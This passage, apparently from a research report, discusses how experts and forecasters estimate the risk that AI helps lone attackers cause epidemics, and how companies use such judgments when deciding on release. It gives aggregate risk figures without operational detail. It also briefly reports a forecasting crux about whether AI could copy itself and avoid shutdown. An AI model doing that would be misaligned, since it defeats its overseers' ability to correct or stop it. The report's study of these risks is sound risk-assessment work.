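Righetti's model of lone-wolf attacks splits the risk into six quantities. Five, from the number of people at each level of training to the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth is the number of deaths. Righetti estimated the risk as it stood and the risk if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed his work gave their own estimates.

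| | Yearly chance of an epidemic at baseline (90% range) | With the AI help (90% range) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 2,000, rising to 14,000 |
| Reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 2,000, rising to 8,000 |

These figures come from the full 2025 report, which the research organisation GovAI published. Righetti's online summary repeats his own probability estimates but says only that the reviewers' medians were similar.

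Splitting the estimate into parts is useful mainly because it shows where the uncertainty comes in. The reviewers' estimates of how many people have the necessary skills spanned a factor of about ten. The range widened to a factor of about 100 for the chance of an epidemic and about 1,000 for expected deaths. Righetti considers the evidence strongest on how many people have the relevant training and how severe epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would turn to terrorism and whether a given pathogen would spread. A government with money for one more study could reasonably spend it on one of those last two questions.

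All the reviewers worked through the whole model, including parts far from their own fields. It would make more sense to ask laboratory biologists about the laboratory work, police and intelligence analysts about detection, terrorism researchers about motive, and epidemiologists about spread. Suppose a specialist is typically wrong by a factor of two on the step she knows and a factor of five on each of four others. If the errors are unrelated, her overall estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about 27. If five specialists each answered only for their own step, their combined estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about five.

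That improvement depends on whether the answers can be combined. A biologist may correctly estimate what share of graduates could do the work, but the few who would attempt an attack might be more determined than the average graduate, or less competent. Each question therefore has to include what the earlier steps have established. Fouchier should have accounted for this kind of dependence when he calculated accident risk, because he multiplied the failure probabilities of safeguards that could fail together. Someone also has to check the combined estimate. Righetti asked his reviewers for an overall guess after they had estimated the parts, and several gave guesses that differed from what their own numbers implied. A large difference shows either that the model has left something out or that the reviewer does not believe one of her inputs.

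Splitting an estimate into parts also cannot account for scenarios left out of the model. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. They welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics but think the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". Righetti chose that scenario deliberately. He says that state programmes and anthrax need separate analysis, and that his result is better read as a lower bound on total biological risk.

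Murray and colleagues have turned the approach into a general procedure. They choose several scenarios, split each into parts, and estimate a value for each part assuming no help from AI. They then pick indicators, such as test scores, and ask experts how much each part would change if a model reached a given score. A computer draws a value from each expert's range for every part, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible results. So far they have applied the procedure mainly to cyberattacks, which happen often enough for people to notice if a prediction of ten times the damage is wrong, a check that is rarely possible in biology.

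### Looking for what would change minds

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 and published in 2024. It was about existential catastrophe from AI in general, not biology. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls.

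Their main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift people's long-run forecasts the most. An invented example from biology is whether a new laboratory trial will find that AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed.

| | Chance the trial finds this | Epidemic risk if it does | Epidemic risk if it does not | Overall risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
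| Worried analyst | 60% | 3% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.19% |

The two estimates are now about a factor of ten apart. The gap will shrink to a factor of three if the trial finds the effect and to a factor of five if it doesn't, so the trial is worth running. A question is not a crux if its answer would change neither estimate, however often people argue about it.

Rosenberg and colleagues found no single question that would settle most of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. They point out that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Forecasts also changed little over the course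 of the discussions. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not credit the discussions for their changes.

Misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. The two groups also mostly differed on what evidence would have changed their minds.

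The result is not a fair estimate of how stubborn experts are, because the institute picked people for their strong disagreement and found the worried ones through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic also spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. Biologists and forecasters arguing about what novices can do in a laboratory may have better cruxes, since many of them changed their estimates after a single trial. For them, the most valuable product of such an exercise would be a short list of experiments that both sides agreed in advance to take seriously.

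### A forecast of 1.5% and a panel at 0.3%

A conditional forecast, or "what if" question, is meant to help officials judge how worried to be when something happens, but one important example seems to have failed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of early 2025, the median expert put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI passed the virology troubleshooting test by early 2026. AI passed within months, but Parry and colleagues still found a median of 0.3% late in 2025.

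The two panels contained different people, 46 experts in the first and 77 experts and superforecasters in the second. If opinions in both panels varied as much as those Parry and colleagues recorded, and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the medians of two panels this size would differ by a factor of five or more about 8% of the time by chance. So chance could explain the gap, though it probably isn't the whole explanation.

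The later survey also counted very costly outbreaks with fewer deaths. Counting more kinds of outbreak can't lower the probability, so the survey's low figure is harder to explain.

New safeguards could explain part of the difference. Anthropic strengthened its precautions during 2025, and the earlier panel had expected good safeguards to remove most of the added risk. But the safeguards the panel considered included legally required checks by DNA suppliers, and the Belfer Center notes that existing US rules still do not bind all private suppliers.

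Perhaps nobody was inconsistent. Suppose an expert in early 2025 thought that if AI passed the test, there was an even chance that it would also be a good laboratory coach. She put the risk at 2.7% if it was a good coach and 0.3% if it wasn't, so she answered the "what if" question with the average, 1.5%. If AI then passed the test but turned out to be a poor coach, she should say 0.3%, because her earlier answer covered every way in which AI might pass the test, and she now knows which one happened.

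But this probably isn't what happened in late 2025. Before seeing the trial's results, the later panel expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate, and still gave a median of 0.3%. Either they saw less danger in that much help than the first panel had, or many people in both surveys gave conditional answers they would not have stood by.

Another pair of answers agrees much better. The experts in the first survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and Parry and colleagues' panel put it at 1.3% if half of the novices in a future trial completed the core laboratory tasks. The conditions are not identical, but both concern practical laboratory skill, and most of the later panel thought that success at one was strongly related to success at the other. People may find it easier to judge what a practical skill would mean for the risk than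 what a test score would.

"What if" questions are still worth asking, but the condition should be as close to the harm as possible, and the question should say which safeguards to assume. Organisers should also ask how likely the condition is to come true and what the risk is if it doesn't. If an expert puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes, and gives AI a 10% chance of passing, her answers imply a risk of about 0.17% if it fails. She may want to revise one of her answers when she sees that. Above all, organisers should question the same people again once the condition has come true. Nobody appears to have done this with the 46 experts, so their 1.5% estimate remains largely untested.

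### Too rare to score

People who forecast catastrophes may never learn whether they were right, so they may not improve the way weather forecasters do, by finding out every morning whether it rained. Righetti cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little information.

If one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, ten years without an epidemic would favour the first by odds of only 1.13 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 250 years without one.

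US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. No manufacturer can fly a new design for that long before selling it, so engineers estimate the figure from parts they can test. A biological risk model can similarly use scores from laboratory trials and forecasts of AI progress. The comparison is limited because an attacker, unlike a mechanical fault, might look for a way around the safeguards.

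Organisers can also check forecasts for contradictions without waiting for a disaster. The specialists in the 2022 tournament gave conflicting answers about engineered pathogens and large attacks, and the organisers could have shown them both answers and asked which one they meant.

These replies justify collecting the forecasts, but they do not fully answer the objection. Correct forecasts about novices in a laboratory are poor evidence that a forecaster is right about terrorists' motives, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to how worried they were about the long run. Researchers can use elicitation to find the weak steps in an argument and rule out some careless estimates, but they cannot yet use it to tell whether 0.3% or 1.5% is nearer the truth.

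### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters are cheap and could answer a thousand versions of the same question without getting bored. They are now about as good as skilled people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to show that they were better, though individual professionals still took the top four places. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

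Choosing the bots carefully mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals. This further supports Cooke's view that organisers should test forecasters before combining their forecasts, and is a reason not to treat 274 opinions as 274 independent pieces of evidence.

The evidence from ForecastBench is less secure. Several AI systems had matched superforecasters there by July 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. *The copier line* raises a different doubt, that a bot can look skilled by staying close to the crowd. On some questions, forecasters can see the price on a prediction market, which already reflects what many people think. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat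 it. Staying close to the crowd is little use on a question where the crowd may be badly wrong.

Some researchers use language models to simulate panels of experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this promising because simulated panels have sometimes given estimates that closely track those of human experts. It adds that researchers validated one such method on tasks like medical classification, which may be much less ambiguous than questions about AI risk. *Scalable Delphi* cites a study in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

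Even close agreement with experts would not show that a model's forecasts are accurate. A model that perfectly imitated the biologists of early 2025 would have reproduced their forecast that AI would match top virologists after 2030. Simulated experts may be more useful for testing questions. An organiser could give them ten wordings of a question, see which ones produce wildly different answers, and fix those before asking virologists.

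A report on biological risk that includes AI forecasts should list them alongside the human forecasts rather than average the two together. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for its own questions, listing forecasts from experts, an online community and three AI systems, along with the systems' reasoning. A company should also not rely on its own model to judge whether that model is safe to release, because this would create a conflict of interest.

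### From judgment to release

AI companies use expert judgment mainly to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Murray and colleagues report that each company's safety framework lists abilities that would be dangerous, attaches safeguards to each level of ability, and commits the company to testing its models. Experts help with the tests, as they did in the protocol-writing trials of Claude Mythos Preview. The company then decides what the results mean and how to respond. For example, the developer of Mythos 5.2 decided to offer the less restricted version only to approved organisations.

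The hardest judgment is often whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The forum post *AI and biological risk* reports that Claude Opus 4 scored above the level of concern on one virology test in 2025 and below it on others. Its results for the next threshold up were ambiguous, and Anthropic said it was difficult to determine what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic found the same kind of decision even less clear for Mythos 5. More testing would help only up to a point, because the company was also unsure where to set the threshold.

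Capability thresholds also leave out how likely the harm is. OpenAI's framework, as Righetti quotes it, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Any epidemic in Righetti's model would meet that definition, whether its chance of happening was one in ten or one in a million. Righetti compares the definition with his estimate of average yearly losses, which is reasonable, but the definition doesn't mention yearly averages.

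Murray and colleagues want limits on risk itself, which regulators could compare with limits in other industries. A company would then have to say how much added risk it accepts and how sure it needs to be. Suppose the limit were a 1% yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic. The median estimate from Righetti's reviewers, 0.6% with help from the AI, would fall below that limit, but their range went up to 3.3%. Unless the rule specified which estimate to use, the company could choose whichever it preferred.

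The choice of panelists matters as much as the rule. Panelists in Anthropic's published biology trials have mostly been biologists, with some people skilled at using language models. They are the right people to judge a protocol, but they have no special knowledge of who might want to use it, and the trials did not ask them about this. A panel meant to judge risk also needs people who study terrorism and policing, AI researchers who can say what the next model will probably do, and a few forecasters with measured track records.

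The Belfer Center calls company frameworks useful but unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. It notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system requiring outside audits or review before release. A company could make its own process more credible by fixing the threshold before testing begins and publishing each expert's estimate, field and source of pay, without names if necessary. Outsiders could then see whether the company followed or overruled its panel.
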